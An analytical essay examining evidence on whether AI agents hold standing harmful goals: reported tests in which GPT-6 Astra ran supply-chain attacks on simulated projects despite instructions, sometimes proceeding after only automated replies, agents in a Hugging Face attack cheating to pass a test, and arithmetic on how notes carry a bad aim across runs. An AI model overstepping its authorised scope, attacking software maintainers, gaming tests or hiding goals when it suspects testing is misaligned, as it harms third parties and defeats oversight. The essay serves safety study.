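AISI next tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with no access to real networks, and Astra attacked simulated software projects unrelated to its assignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives lower figures, taken from the description of AISI's tests in OpenAI's documentation for the model. According to that documentation, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited internet use.

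The 12% and 29.2% rates cannot come from the same runs scored in the same way, because any mixture of the two sets of instructions would give a rate between 0.4% and 12%, and counting only completed attacks would lower it. The 29.2% probably comes from other scenarios that gave a stronger incentive to attack, or perhaps from a different version of the test, since AISI published that figure more than three weeks after Astra's release. Neither article explains the gap. It seems safest to treat the two rates as results of separate tests, without averaging them or choosing one as Astra's true rate.

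Forbidding internet use cut the rate of attacks by a factor of 30, and this effect matters more to the question of goals than the exact rate does. Such a large drop makes the attacks look like part of an assigned task whose limits were unclear. An agent with a standing goal would probably have kept attacking despite the instruction, unless it was hiding the goal.

That exception is hard to rule out, because Astra often noticed that its surroundings might be simulated and may have behaved differently as a result. Gooding reports some evidence against it: Astra tried to ask for permission 81% of the time in runs chosen as likely to produce violations, and an agent secretly following its own plan would probably ask less often. But Astra went ahead 27% of the time after receiving only automated messages, so asking did not always restrain it.

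According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra proposed the attack after AISI had given it a summary of earlier failed attempts. The results therefore don't show how often Astra would propose it without that summary.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does, whereas AISI found that Astra carried out more unsanctioned attacks than Sol. Both can be true, since the two sets of tests covered different situations. If both are true, how readily a model exceeds its scope depends heavily on the situation, so results from one test are a poor predictor of results in another.

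### Whether long runs stay on course

If agents became more erratic the longer they worked, few long runs would end in a finished cascade. Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies from attempt to attempt, rises with longer reasoning. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family. Long reasoning may just reflect a hard question, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, though they were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and may have been less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

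In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that approaches the best value of a mathematical function step by step. Incoherence rose with each step. Larger models learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it steadily over a long sequence. This gives premise 3 some support, though a toy problem is very different from the work of an agent that can test its own code and try again.

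However, the measure can make purposeful misconduct look random. Suppose an agent attacks with probability *p* in each run, and score an attack as 1 and restraint, the correct behavior, as 0. With the squared error that Hägele and colleagues use for coding tasks, the total error is *p*, bias² is *p*², and variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so

error-incoherence = 1 − *p*

Astra's 60 attacks in 499 runs would score as highly incoherent, at 0.88, even if an attack involved a long series of well-directed steps, including innocent contributions to earn the trust of a project's maintainers. This scoring always counts a rare attack as incoherent, however carefully the agent carries it out.

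Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that they could measure bias only on tasks with a known right answer, and they warn that consistent errors could come to dominate if training rewards the wrong thing. The Hugging Face attack may be an example, since hundreds of agents put passing the test above the rules. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts at a question reduces variance in proportion to the number of attempts, without changing bias. An agent usually can't repeat its actions in the world this way, but the researchers expect other ways of correcting errors to help too. The agents on the message board could correct errors because they checked and reproduced one another's findings.

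### A bad aim in one run out of 1,000

Suppose a bad aim appears in one run in 1,000, and a cascade needs three runs that share it. If the runs are independent, the chance that all three have it is

(1/1,000)³ = 1 in a billion

This is the intuition behind premise 4, but notes change the calculation. Suppose each run leaves notes that carry the aim to the next run 90% of the time. Only the first run has to come up with the aim, so the chance that ten runs in a row all have it is

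(1/1,000) × 0.9⁹ ≈ 3.9 in 10,000

Ten linked runs are therefore almost 390,000 times as likely to all share the aim as three independent runs. A single run is only about 2.6 times as likely to have the aim as all ten linked runs are.

The result depends heavily on how reliably the notes carry the aim from one run to the next. With 100 runs and a 90% chance of carrying it each time, the probability falls to about 3 in 100 million. At 99%, it is 3.7 in 10,000, almost the same as for ten runs at 90%.

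Nobody knows the right figure for a destructive plan. The closest evidence is that over 90% of the active agents on the message board joined the Hugging Face attack, but those agents were already looking for ways to cheat and expected the attack to help. The later agents in AISI's tests also had the same challenge as the agent whose accounts they used. So 90% may be reasonable for runs that share a task but is probably much too high for other runs.

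The one-in-a-billion figure can also be wrong even without any notes, because it assumes the runs are independent. If one setup in 1,000 contains something that triggers the aim in every run, three runs in the same setup will all have the aim one time in 1,000. Opus 4.7's four attacks on the same company had a shared cause of this kind.

Limited memory also makes one long run resemble several shorter ones. A model can take in only so much text at once, and the records of the agents in the Hugging Face attack often ran to many millions of tokens. An agent in such a long run probably has to work partly from summaries of what it did earlier. A two-day run is then rather like ten runs of four or five hours that share a file, because in both cases the later work depends on what the agent wrote down before.

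A new run usually brings a new instruction, and the developer can read or delete the file before it starts. If the next run has the same task and the file is still there, the two runs differ little from one long run. A fresh copy without the file might show no interest in the project, and so no sign of a standing goal, even though copies with the file went on to finish the design.
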